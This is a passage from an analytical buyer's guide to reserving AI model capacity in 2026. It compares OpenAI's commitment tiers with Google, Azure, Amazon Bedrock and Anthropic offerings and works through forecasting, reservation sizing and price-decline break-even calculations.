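Google sells something close to the two halves of Guaranteed Capacity as separate products. The discount comes from a savings plan, which does not reserve any machines. Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026) reported in August that customers get 10% off if they commit to a monthly level of spending for one year, or 20% off if they commit for three. The plan covers a wide range of Google's AI products, and according to Google Cloud's *Flexible Savings Plans*, customers lose any part of the commitment they have not used by the end of each month.

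Google sells Provisioned Throughput, which it describes as a fixed-cost subscription that reserves a specific amount of throughput. Terms run from one week to one year. According to Google Cloud's *Purchase Provisioned Throughput*, a customer can increase an order mid-term but cannot cancel it, and must keep paying even if Google discontinues the model. The customer can move the order to another model from the same developer, usually within ten business days, but cannot switch from Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude.

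Google's three-month and one-year Provisioned Throughput subscriptions count towards its savings commitment but get no further discount from it. OpenAI doesn't state how Guaranteed Capacity and Reserved Tier combine, but it may well have a similar rule. A buyer who has budgeted for a discount on everything should check with OpenAI before signing.

A customer can compare OpenAI's discount with Google's, which is 20% for three years with no promise of capacity. If OpenAI's is smaller, the difference is roughly the price of the guarantee to the customer, who can decide whether the guarantee is worth that much. The comparison is loose because the two companies sell different models at different prices.

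Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, separates price from capacity even more sharply. Customers deploy "provisioned throughput units" and pay for them by the hour. They can then lower the hourly rate by buying a one-month or one-year reservation. Despite their name, Microsoft warns, these reservations "don't reserve capacity". The running deployment holds the machines. A company that buys a one-year reservation first may find no capacity available to deploy, so Microsoft advises deploying before buying the reservation.

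The same warning applies to a customer that shuts down its deployment at night to save money, because the capacity might be gone in the morning. Microsoft recommends keeping a permanent deployment large enough for production traffic, even though some of it will be idle.

In return, Azure's units are not tied to one model. A customer can move them to any supported model that Microsoft hosts and sells directly in the region, if there is capacity. The traffic they cover depends on the model. A hundred units process 475,000 input tokens per minute on GPT-5 but only 240,000 on GPT-5.4, so a company that moved to the newer model would need about twice as many units for the same traffic and would pay more.

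Amazon Bedrock has had a Reserved tier since November 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) announced it for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Customers reserve input and output tokens per minute for one or three months, and traffic above the reservation moves automatically to the standard service. AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* lists a minimum of 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens per minute.

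*How to Match Bedrock Pricing to Workload Rhythm*, a post on the developer blog Barking Iguana, works through the prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fully used one-month reservation costs exactly as much as pay-as-you-go, and a three-month term takes 10% off. At those rates, the minimum reservation costs about $21,700 a month. In the post's main example, a customer assistant handles eight requests per second at its peak and two at night. Reserving three quarters of the peak raises the monthly bill from $82,500 to $136,700, because much of the reservation goes unused overnight. The example is invented, but the arithmetic is sound, and any business whose demand falls at night will face a similar problem.

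Bedrock's Reserved tier may not help a company that wants OpenAI's models. *Amazon Bedrock Pricing Explained*, a guide by the cloud consultancy Caylent, reported in July 2026 that Amazon listed only standard processing for GPT-5.6. A company could use the model through Bedrock but apparently could not reserve capacity for it.

Anthropic has stopped selling capacity reservations. Its Priority Tier, now open only to customers with existing commitments, reserved a number of tokens per minute on one version of Claude for one to twelve months. Priority Tier doesn't cover the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Service tiers*. A customer with months left on its commitment can therefore have guaranteed access to an old model but only standard access to the new one it wants. This is the strongest reason to get the right to new models in writing.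 OpenAI is better than Anthropic or Amazon in this respect because it offers Reserved Tier on what it calls its "most demanded models".

Amazon and Anthropic both "target" 99.5% uptime. A target is weaker than an SLA because missing it does not by itself entitle the customer to anything. OpenAI's promise of 99.9% for Scale Tier is higher and firmer. An older version of OpenAI's sales page shows that this promise came with credits, and that a customer received the larger of the two credits if OpenAI missed both the uptime and the speed promise in a month.

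In the table, a dash marks a term that a buyer should confirm with the seller.

| Option | Unit | Term | Price against pay-as-you-go | Uptime and speed | Freedom to change model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reserved instances (former product) | Dedicated machines | 3 months or 1 year | Depends on tokens processed; 1 year about 15% cheaper than 3 months | 99.5% uptime commitment | Yes, through OpenAI's support team |
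| OpenAI Scale Tier | TPM on one model version | At least 30 days | 67% more on GPT-5.4 at full use | 99.9% uptime SLA and a speed SLA | Only by cancelling units and buying others |
| OpenAI Fast mode | Tokens | None | Double on GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | 99.9% uptime SLA; no speed SLA on GPT-6 models | Yes, with every request |
| OpenAI Reserved Tier | Dollars per minute on one model | – | Equal at full use, if a reserved dollar costs a dollar | – | – |
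| OpenAI Guaranteed Capacity | Dollars per year | 1 to 3 years | Discount of unpublished size | No published figure | Yes, among "supported" models |
| Azure provisioned throughput | Processing units | Hourly, or 1 month or 1 year for a discount | – | Speed target for each model | Yes, if capacity is available |
| Amazon Bedrock Reserved tier | Input and output TPM | 1 or 3 months | Equal at full use on Claude Sonnet 4.6; 10% less for 3 months | 99.5% uptime target | – |
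| Google Provisioned Throughput | Processing units | 1 week to 1 year | – | – | Yes, within one developer's models |
| Google Flexible Savings Plan | Dollars per month | 1 or 3 years | 10% or 20% less | None; lowers the price only | Yes, among eligible products |
| Anthropic Priority Tier (closed to new customers) | Input and output TPM on one model version | 1 to 12 months | – | 99.5% uptime target | No |

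### Which workload suits which option

Batch processing is a better choice than any of these reservations for work that can wait. OpenAI's Batch service costs half the list price and returns results within 24 hours. Barking Iguana's second example is a company that writes 80,000 reports every Sunday morning. Amazon's batch service cuts the company's monthly bill from $7,392 to $3,696, while a reservation would sit idle for 162 of the week's 168 hours. Google has announced discounts of up to 50% for tasks that customers let it postpone to quieter hours, so its customers may soon save as much by waiting.

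For live traffic that is heavy only in office hours, Fast mode is usually cheaper than a reservation. Suppose a company's requests to GPT-6 Sol cost $10 per minute at list price for eight hours a day and $2 per minute for the other sixteen. It would pay:

- $6,720 a day on pay-as-you-go
- $11,520 with Fast mode in office hours only
- $14,400 with a Reserved Tier reservation of $10 per minute

The reservation becomes cheaper than Fast mode when the busy period lasts more than about 10 hours and 40 minutes. A company that serves both Europe and America may reach that point, but one with customers in a single country probably will not. Either company could reserve less capacity than it uses at its peak, which the next section considers. If the rate limit is the obstacle, Fast mode will not help, and the company should first ask OpenAI for a higher limit.

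Reserved Tier suits a company with steady traffic to one recent model, for example from a system that screens payments at all hours. Little of the capacity OpenAI sets aside sits idle, so the company pays close to list price for it. The company should still avoid a long commitment unless it can move the reservation to a newer model.

Scale Tier now makes sense mainly for a company that must stay on an older model. An insurer that has spent months checking how GPT-5.4 handles claims may not want to repeat the work for each new release. With Scale Tier, it can reserve that version a month at a time, as long as OpenAI keeps offering it.

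Guaranteed Capacity fits a large company that is confident about its total spending but not about which products and models it will use. If the company also runs a service that must not fail at busy times, and OpenAI will not write a tokens-per-minute rate into the contract, the company should set aside part of its budget for Reserved Tier.

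## Estimating how much to commit

On its product page, OpenAI invites customers to "right-size" Guaranteed Capacity to their forecast demand, but doesn't explain how. A buyer needs to estimate its spending over a whole year to choose a commitment, and to know its minute-by-minute usage to size any reservation on top of that. A company can get the yearly total roughly right and still badly misjudge its busiest minutes.

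### Measuring current use

Many companies don't know what they use today. Finance chiefs often get a large bill for tokens without knowing which team or product used them, according to Lan Guan of Accenture, a consultancy that sells help with such problems (Fortune, July 2026). According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Usage API*, however, OpenAI's customers can count their tokens by the minute, hour or day and split the count by model, project and user.

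The input token total in these records includes cached tokens, according to *Usage*, OpenAI's reference guide to the data. Cached tokens cost a tenth as much as other input on the GPT-6 models, so a company that multiplies the total by the full input price can overstate its bill several times over. OpenAI also reports cached and uncached input separately, so the company can price each at its own rate.

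Refused requests use no tokens, so a count of tokens used misses them. If OpenAI often refused a company's requests on busy afternoons, the company will underestimate its peak demand unless it adds those requests from its own logs.

Peak demand can be far above the average. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta distributes more than 300 million requests a day among AI models. Over three months, one model that classifies posts and live video needed 25 graphics processors to keep up with average demand, and at least 99 to serve the busiest hour without delay. Low average use also doesn't guarantee fast answers. In one case from *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), a planning tool for groups of model-serving machines, the machines miss their speed target at only 30% average use.

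OpenAI bases its Scale Tier recommendation on 30 days of traffic. That is a reasonable start for a one-month purchase but not for a one-year commitment, since a retailer that measured only October, for example, would miss its busiest weeks.

### Separating the work that can wait

The next step is to ask each team how late a result can arrive before anyone minds. The answers vary a lot between companies. Stokely, Nadgir and colleagues (2025) found in *Shaved Ice* that only about 5% of the work at the data company Snowflake, mainly software tests and builds, could move to quieter hours. At Meta, nobody waits for any of the requests that Novotny and colleagues describe, but some results must arrive within half an hour to be useful.

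Meta used this freedom to get more out of capacity it had reserved from an outside provider. Its old system sent requests at a fixed rate and used 88% of the reservation. A new system queued excess requests and adjusted the rate every 15 seconds, and use rose to about 95%. The two figures come from different weeks, so a larger backlog may explain part of the rise.

Some automated work can't wait. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues analysed 11.7 million requests over two weeks on an agent platform at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026). Software rather than a person started 36% of the tasks. Among the automated tasks that recurred, 88% belonged to groups that typically ran at least every 30 minutes. A check that runs every few minutes is probably useless if it's delayed until midnight. But this work was spread fairly evenly over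 the day, so it's a good candidate for a reservation.

### Converting tokens to dollars

Take the top option on OpenAI's sign-up form, one billion tokens per minute. A customer that used that much in every minute of the year would use

1,000,000,000 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 526 trillion tokens

At an illustrative average price of $1 per million tokens across input, cached input and output, using one billion tokens per minute would cost about $526 million a year. For scale, OpenAI (2025) reported at its October 2025 developer conference that its whole API platform processed six billion tokens per minute. If one billion is the customer's peak and its average is a quarter of that, the yearly cost falls to about $131 million.

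The blended price is the weak point in this calculation. On Ant Group's platform, the median request had about 70,000 input tokens and 188 output tokens, and the median share of cached input was 98%. The table uses autumn 2026 list prices to compare a request like that with the earlier uncached mix, in which one tenth of the tokens are output.

| Model | Price per million tokens, uncached mix | Price per million tokens, agent request | One billion TPM for a year, uncached mix | One billion TPM for a year, agent requests |
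|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.14 | $0.013 | $74 million | $7 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.80 | $0.26 | $1.5 billion | $137 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14.00 | $1.30 | $7.4 billion | $684 million |

The agent figures are rough because they combine three separate medians into one request and leave out the charge for storing text in the cache. Even so, the mix of tokens changes the cost about tenfold on the same model. A company should calculate its own blended price for each model and recalculate it whenever a team changes its prompts.

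A buyer can also misjudge capacity by counting raw tokens. One GPT-5.4 output token uses as much of a Scale Tier unit as six input tokens. Without caching, a workload of one million tokens per minute therefore needs 1.25 million tokens of reserved capacity if 5% of its tokens are output, and 3.5 million if half are.

### Why peaks cost more under a reservation

Suppose a company sends one model $4 worth of requests a minute, at list price, for 12 hours a day and sends nothing for the other 12. On pay-as-you-go, it pays $2,880 a day. Its average use is $2 a minute, so it might reserve that amount through Reserved Tier. If reserved capacity is charged at list price, the reservation costs $2,880 a day, including idle hours, and the extra $2 a minute in the busy hours adds $1,440. The total is $4,320, or 50% more for the same work.

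A yearly spending commitment has no such penalty. The company could commit about $1.05 million, or $2,880 for each day of the year, and spend it at any hour, making up for a quiet week in a later one. It would lose money only if it spent less than that over the whole year.

Few companies stop sending requests entirely at night. On Ant Group's platform, requests on weekday nights were at 17.6% of the daytime level. If the company in the example had the same pattern, the $2 reservation would cost 28% more than pay-as-you-go, rather than 50% more.

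Work that can wait is usually a reason to reserve less. If half of the daytime work could wait until night, the company could fill the reservation exactly and pay $2,880. Without a reservation, it could send that half to OpenAI's Batch service for $720 and pay $2,160 in total.

### A rule for the last unit reserved

A company can decide how much to reserve by considering one unit of capacity at a time. Let a unit be enough capacity to process $1 of requests, at list price, in each minute. Demand reaches the first unit almost all the time and the last one perhaps only on a busy afternoon. The decision about the last unit depends on five quantities:

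- *P*, the share of minutes in which demand reaches the unit
- *r*, the cost of reserving the unit for a minute
- *p*, the pay-as-you-go price of the same use
- *s*, the chance that OpenAI would refuse the requests without a reservation
- *L*, the company's loss when OpenAI refuses them

In a minute when demand does not reach the unit, the reservation saves nothing. When demand does reach it, the reservation saves the company *p* if OpenAI would have served the requests anyway, and *L* if OpenAI would have refused them. The company should reserve the unit if the expected saving at least covers the cost:

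*P* × [(1 − *s*)*p* + *sL*] ≥ *r*

If the reservation costs $0.85 for each dollar of use (*r* = 0.85, *p* = 1) and OpenAI never refuses a request (*s* = 0), the company should reserve only the units that it uses at least 85% of the time. If OpenAI refuses 2% of requests and each refusal costs the company 20 times the price of the request, the bracket comes to 0.98 + 0.40 = 1.38, and the threshold falls to 0.85 ÷ 1.38, or about 62%. On GPT-6 Sol, a request with 3,000 input and 500 output tokens costs 1.1 cents, so the loss per refusal would be 22 cents.

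A Reserved Tier reservation at face value (*r* = 1) is harder to justify. Without refusals, the threshold is 100%, so the company would at best break even. With the same 2% of refusals, the threshold falls to about 72%.

The company has to estimate *s* for the minutes when it needs the unit, because a yearly average can hide a short, severe shortage. Meta also used on-demand capacity shared with the provider's other customers. On three consecutive mornings, that capacity nearly disappeared, and the number of completed requests fell to a few percent of normal. The losses lasted 26 hours in all, or 0.3% of a year. Meta's requests could wait, and the queue emptied within two to three hours of each recovery, so its *L* was close to zero, but a company serving customers through a chat window would have lost three mornings of business.

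This can justify reserving capacity for a peak. Suppose demand reaches a unit in only 20% of minutes, but OpenAI would refuse a fifth of unreserved requests in those minutes. With *L* still at 20, the expected saving is 0.2 × (0.8 + 4) = $0.96, which is more than the $0.85 cost. This assumes that OpenAI never refuses reserved requests. If it sometimes does, the company should multiply *L* by the difference between the refusal rates for unreserved and reserved requests, which it can measure with the second, uncommitted account described earlier.

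If a company can always fill idle units with work it would otherwise send to Batch, each otherwise idle minute still saves $0.50, and the threshold without refusals falls from 85% to 70%. Reserved Tier excludes Batch, so the company would have to send this work as ordinary requests. A company may also be unable to use everything it has reserved. When Meta deliberately sent its provider more requests than the reservation could take, use stayed at 93–95%, and Novotny and colleagues concluded that the provider's admission system set the limit. The provider later updated the system, and use reached 99% in a week with a constant backlog. If only 95% of a reservation is usable, the effective price rises from $0.85 to about $0.89.

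### Applying the rule to a yearly commitment

For a yearly commitment, *P* becomes the chance that the year's spending reaches the last committed dollar. The buyer therefore needs to forecast a range of outcomes and give each a rough probability. The figures below are invented.

| Spending over the year, at list price | Chance of this outcome | Chance of spending at least this much |
|---|---|---|
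| $6 million | 10% | 100% |
| $10 million | 20% | 90% |
| $15 million | 40% | 70% |
| $25 million | 20% | 30% |
| $40 million | 10% | 10% |

With a 15% discount and no refusals, the threshold is 85%, so the company should commit only enough to cover $10 million of use. If refusals lower the threshold to 62% and the guarantee actually protects against them, the company should commit enough to cover $15 million. A finance department might commit about $17.6 million, the average of these outcomes, but that is more than either amount because the two high outcomes pull the average up.

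This assumes that the company loses whatever it has not spent by the end of the year. *OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity* noted in June that OpenAI had not documented whether unused amounts roll over. If they do, the company can safely commit more.

### What research says about reserving under uncertainty

The rule is a version of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one. *Robust KV Cache Management for LLM Serving under Output Token Length Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same problem to decide how much memory a machine should set aside for an answer of unknown length. Most research on what customers should buy is about ordinary cloud computing, where discounts are much larger.

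Stokely and colleagues studied three years of Snowflake's demand for virtual machines, which are rented shares of a cloud company's computers. On average, on-demand machines cost 2.1 times as much as machines on a three-year commitment. At that ratio the threshold is 48%, so Snowflake should commit even to machines that it uses about half the time. Google's three-year discount of 20% raises the threshold to 80%. A finance team that committed to AI models the way it commits to cloud machines would therefore commit far too much.

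The formula in *Shaved Ice* also needs correcting before use. It weights on-demand use at 2.1 and unused commitment at 1, then finds the commitment level with the lowest total. But a company also pays for the committed capacity it uses, so on-demand use costs only 1.1 more than committed use and should be weighted at 1.1. The 2.1 weight makes the commitment too large, so that demand exceeds it 32% of the time instead of 48%.

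Snowflake's method for timing its purchases is more useful. Customers can usually add to a commitment but not reduce it, so Stokely and colleagues calculate the best level for the next week, the next two weeks and so on up to a year, and commit to the lowest result. In December 2023, the best level was 79 units for the coming week alone but 72.4 for the coming two weeks, because demand would drop for Christmas in the second week. Committing to the lower level cut the cost over the two weeks by about 1.5%. The method works for OpenAI's customers only if OpenAI lets them add to a commitment during the term.

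*To Reserve or Not to Reserve* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2013) gives a sensible rule for a company with no usable forecast. The company starts with only on-demand machines and reserves one once its on-demand use over the past reservation period would have justified the reservation. In the paper's example, a one-year reservation for an Amazon machine cost $69 and lowered the hourly price from $0.08 to $0.039, so the company would reserve one after about 1,680 hours of on-demand use within a year.

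Wang and colleagues proved that this method never costs more than 2 − *α* times what a company with perfect foresight would pay, where *α* is the share of the on-demand price that the customer still pays after reserving. At Amazon *α* is 0.49, so the worst case is 1.51 times the ideal cost. A second version, which chooses at random how long to wait before reserving, lowers the limit on the average cost to *e*/(*e* − 1 + *α*) times the ideal, or 1.23 times at Amazon. No method without a forecast can guarantee better ratios for every price and pattern of demand.

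In a simulation with the computing demands of 933 Google users, the two methods cost on average 19% and 24% less than buying everything on demand. Reserving capacity for all demand cost more than 16 times as much as buying on demand, because many users needed a lot of capacity only briefly. But reserving for all demand was cheapest for users with steady demand.

These guarantees are less useful to OpenAI's customers than they look. A customer that pays for a whole reservation in advance has an *α* of zero, so it is guaranteed only to pay no more than twice the ideal cost. With a 15% discount, a company that never reserves anything pays at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, times the ideal cost. If price is the only concern, pay-as-you-go is therefore safer. But Wang and colleagues assume that the on-demand price stays fixed, which is doubtful for AI models, and that on-demand capacity is always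 available, whereas Guaranteed Capacity exists because it may not be.

### Why agents make forecasts unreliable

An agent's token use is harder to predict than a chat request's, because the agent decides for itself how many steps to take and usually sends the model everything from the earlier steps again at each new one. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 500 programming tasks to eight models, four times each. The most expensive run of a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models also predicted their own token use poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual tokens, and their predictions were consistently too low. The newest models in the study were from around the end of 2025, so current ones may do better.

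Differences in cost between individual tasks largely average out over a yearly budget. If the cost of a task typically varies by as much as its average, the total for 10,000 independent tasks varies by only about 1%. Changes that affect many tasks at once can shift the total much more. Bai and colleagues found that two of the models used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 did on the same work, so changing models can make a forecast badly wrong even if the number of tasks stays the same.

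Zheng and colleagues found that 5% of sessions on Ant Group's platform produced 56% of all requests, while the median session had two. A forecast based on the number of employees with access would miss the few people who account for most of the spending.

Companies can greatly underestimate how much they will spend on AI. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Uber had used up its annual AI coding budget within four months, which means it spent at least three times as fast as planned. Engineers at a large company and at a start-up each told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about a tenfold rise in token spending over six months. In a May survey of more than 1,400 IT leaders by the research firm IDC (2026), the biggest barrier to evaluating AI vendors' prices was difficulty budgeting for token-based pricing.

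Projecting tenfold growth every six months over a three-year commitment would be a mistake. Usage would grow a hundredfold in the first year, which few budgets could cover. Some of the demand was also artificial. The Pragmatic Engineer describes developers who ran agents just to climb internal rankings of token use, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". A company can end that abruptly with a spending cap, and engineers can cut legitimate use just as fast. One team at Meta reduced the output and reasoning tokens in each of its requests almost fivefold.

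The low forecast should assume that the company caps staff use and switches to shorter answers or a cheaper model. The high forecast should assume that a new agent succeeds. If a company can't assign even rough probabilities to these outcomes, it should commit only to the capacity its steadiest products already use.

### Spotting a wrong commitment early

A company should compare its spending with the commitment every month, allowing for expected growth over the year. If monthly spending rises steadily and doubles between January and December, only about 18% of the year's total falls in the first three months. A company that expected to have used 25% by then would think it had committed too much, even though it was on plan.

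Over-commitment often shows up in tokens per request before total spending falls. Better caching, shorter prompts or a cheaper model can reduce the cost of each task while the number of tasks still grows. *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol in September at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-6 Sol. A company that moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol would use up its commitment half as fast for the same number of tokens. With a reservation, the sign of over-commitment is a growing share of unused minutes during working hours, since the company may have planned for idle nights.

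When a commitment is too small, spending exceeds the plan and more of the traffic falls outside the reservation. Refused requests in the busiest hours are another sign, though they may only mean that OpenAI is short of capacity. For work that can wait, the age of the oldest request in the queue is a better measure. The customer needs more capacity if the queue is longer each morning, but not if it empties every night.

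Committing to too little is usually easier to correct than committing to too much, because the company can buy more at list price while it negotiates. It can't do this if OpenAI has sold its allocation and is refusing pay-as-you-go requests, so a company that depends on the guarantee should ask for more capacity when its high forecast starts to look likely, before requests are refused.

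## Deciding whether the discount is worth one, two or three years

A customer that commits gets a lower price but risks paying for capacity it never uses. Over one year, that risk comes mostly from the customer overestimating its own needs, while over three years it also comes from possible OpenAI price cuts, because the same work would then cost less but the commitment would stay the same.

### The break-even point

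Let *V* be the list-price value of the use that a commitment covers, and *d* the discount. The customer pays (1 − *d*)*V* even if it uses less. If it uses only a share *u* of what it has bought, pay-as-you-go would have cost *uV*. The commitment therefore saves money only if

*u* > 1 − *d*

At a 15% discount, reportedly about typical for large buyers, the customer saves money only by using more than 85% of what the commitment covers. At a 10% discount the threshold is 90%, and at 30% it is 70%.

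A customer can lose much more than it can save. On $10 million of covered use, a 15% discount saves at most $1.5 million a year, while a customer that stops using the service altogether loses $8.5 million.

A buyer can also lose the whole discount by committing to the wrong amount. Suppose a company expects to use $10 million at list price and signs a commitment for $10 million. If OpenAI counts use at the discounted price, the company draws down only $8.5 million and owes the other $1.5 million as a shortfall. It pays $10 million, the same as on pay-as-you-go, when a commitment of $8.5 million would have covered the same use.

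### A three-year example

Take a company that commits $8.5 million a year for three years, enough to cover use worth $10 million a year at list price. Its token volume stays flat, and list prices fall 30% at the start of the second year and again at the start of the third. On pay-as-you-go, it would pay

$10 million + $7 million + $4.9 million = $21.9 million

The commitment costs $25.5 million, so the company loses $3.6 million on a contract it signed to save money.

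The company can still break even if its use grows enough. In the second year, its use must cost $8.5 million at the new prices, which takes 8.5 ÷ 7 = 1.21 times the starting volume. In the third year, it takes 8.5 ÷ 4.9 = 1.73 times the starting volume. The table shows other combinations, with any use beyond the commitment charged at list price.

| List prices | Token volume | Pay-as-you-go, three years | With the commitment | Result |
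|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Flat | $30.0 million | $25.5 million | Saves $4.5 million |
| Stable | Up 20% a year | $36.4 million | $31.9 million | Saves $4.5 million |
| Down 30% a year | Flat | $21.9 million | $25.5 million | Loses $3.6 million |
| Down 30% a year | Up 20% a year | $25.5 million | $25.5 million | Even |
| Down 30% a year | Up 50% a year | $31.5 million | $27.0 million | Saves $4.5 million |
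| Down 50% a year | Flat | $17.5 million | $25.5 million | Loses $8.0 million |

The company saves at most $4.5 million, however fast it grows, because the extra use earns no discount. Growth only helps it keep the discount it already has.

If volume stays flat, a 15% discount over three years offsets a price fall of about 16% a year. Offsetting a fall of 30% a year would take a 27% discount.

The example also favors the commitment by assuming that prices stay flat in the first year. If they instead fell smoothly at 30% a year, the first year's use would cost $8.4 million on pay-as-you-go, and even a one-year commitment would cost slightly more than that.

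All of this assumes that OpenAI takes the discount off the list price at the time of use. If the contract fixed the price of each token at signing, growth would not help. After the first 30% cut, the company would be paying 85 cents for tokens with a list price of 70 cents. A clause that passes on price cuts is therefore worth a lot in a long contract.

### How OpenAI's prices moved in 2026

Since May, 30% a year has been far too low a guess for most of OpenAI's models, and the change for the flagship has been in the opposite direction.

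In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. That was double the price of GPT-5.4, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). GPT-5.5 was still the flagship when Altman announced Guaranteed Capacity. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presented a mid-range model, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price.

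On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, by 80% and that of Terra by 20%, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). It did not change the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest. The cuts came three weeks after launch, whereas price cuts often come months after, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out.

On 21 August, VeitB announced a three-month price cut for GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's developer forum, in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026). Input became 20% cheaper and output a third cheaper, and Amazon lowered its own price the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). With two months of the offer left, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting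 API Prices by 50%* (2026).

The table compares the launch prices of the GPT-5.6 models with late November prices from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. Prices are in dollars per million input and output tokens. The last column uses the same uncached token mix as earlier.

| Type of model | GPT-5.6 launch price | Late November price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna (small) | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 (GPT-6 Luna) | −91% |
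| Terra (mid-range) | $2.50 / $15 | $1 / $5 (GPT-6.1 Terra) | −63% |
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 (GPT-6.2 Sol) | −63% |
| OpenAI's best model at the time | $5 / $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $8 / $40 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | +49% |

The price of the best model rose because OpenAI introduced a more expensive model above Sol. OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September at $10 and $50. On 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra for 20% less, which is still about three times the price of GPT-5.4.

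For agents, the November cut was much larger than a fifth. Agents send mostly cached input, and OpenAI lowered its price from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens. The typical agent request on Ant Group's platform, described earlier, costs 9.2 cents on GPT-6 Astra and 4.6 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra, excluding the charge for storing text in the cache. The same request became 37% cheaper between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, although the headline price stayed at $2 and $10. A company that follows only headline prices could miss that its commitment has become far too large.

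A customer usually has to change models to get the lower price. GPT-6 Astra still cost $10 and $50 after its cheaper successor came out. Falling prices therefore matter less to an insurer that has approved one model version and can't easily switch, so a long commitment is safer for it than for a company that upgrades at every release.

### Whether prices will keep falling

OpenAI attributes the July cuts to greater efficiency. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software that runs on the chips, which helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20%, and its experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI expects such gains to come faster as the models improve. But gains of this size explain only part of an 80% cut, and competition probably accounts for much of the rest. Axios pointed to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download, and Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer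 Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) cited both Anthropic and Chinese models as background to the August cut.

Neither cause looks likely to disappear within three years, and competition now seems to affect the prices of even the best models, though for a while it did not appear to. GPT-6 Astra launched at the same price as Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's flagship. The news site Forkast argued that both companies were deliberately keeping prices up because a price war would hurt their margins just before they went public. That motive may well be real, but the prices lasted only about eleven weeks. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) records that by 17 November both companies had cut the price of their best model by a fifth, to $8 and $40.

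OpenAI has announced at least one price increase. Its Ultrafast service costs three times the standard price on the GPT-6.2 models until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March. Unless its contract fixes the lower multiple, a trading firm that depends on Ultrafast will use up its commitment twice as fast from then on, so it has little reason to fear a shortfall.

### What a commitment signed in May would have done

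Suppose a company signed a one-year commitment of $8.5 million on 19 May 2026, when its usage was worth $10 million a year at GPT-5.5's price. Suppose also that its volume stays flat, its token mix is the uncached one used above, and prices don't change again before May 2027. Whether the commitment breaks even then depends on which models the company moves to.

| What the company does | The year's use at list price | With the commitment | Result |
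|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on GPT-5.5 | $10.0 million | $8.5 million | Saves $1.5 million |
| Moves to each new Sol on release | $5.7 million | $8.5 million | Loses $2.8 million |
| Moves to Astra, with the same number of tokens | $14.2 million | $12.7 million | Saves $1.5 million |
| Moves to Astra, which needs a third of the tokens | $6.6 million | $8.5 million | Loses $1.9 million |

The second row is the most worrying for a buyer. In it, an ordinary company that switches to each better and cheaper model when it comes out loses a third of its commitment within a year.

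The last two rows differ only in how many tokens Astra needs for a task. The lower figure comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which, according to the software company MindStudio, measured GPT-6 Astra using about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks. At that rate Astra costs slightly less per task, even though its price per token is two and a half times as high. MindStudio still considers Astra expensive for general one-off requests, so a company with that kind of traffic would be closer to the third row.

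### Cost per task

The number of tokens per task can change the bill as much as the price per token can, and it doesn't always fall. Willison, a software developer, asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At maximum effort, the drawing cost 89 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra and 63 cents on GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was a fifth cheaper per token but cost 40% more for the drawing, so it must have used about 75% more tokens. One effort level down, the newer model cost less, at 18 cents against 34. These are single drawings and another run could differ, but they show that an engineer can multiply a bill by five by changing one setting.

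Results from professional work mostly point to lower costs. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long office tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, reported 34.5% fewer output tokens on its legal tasks, which, together with the lower price, nearly halves the cost of output. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so a buyer will probably see smaller gains on its own work, which it can measure by testing the model there.

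The largest savings go to companies whose needs stay the same. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Luna matched the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. A company that was happy with those older models could have cut its bill by 94%, and would have needed 14 times as many tasks to break even on a commitment it had signed the year before. But many companies spend such savings on harder work or longer-running agents, and the tenfold rises in token spending described earlier support this. That is the best reason not to take the flat-volume example too literally. Before relying on higher spending to fill a commitment, a finance department should ask which of its products would absorb the savings.

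### Discounts that need no long commitment

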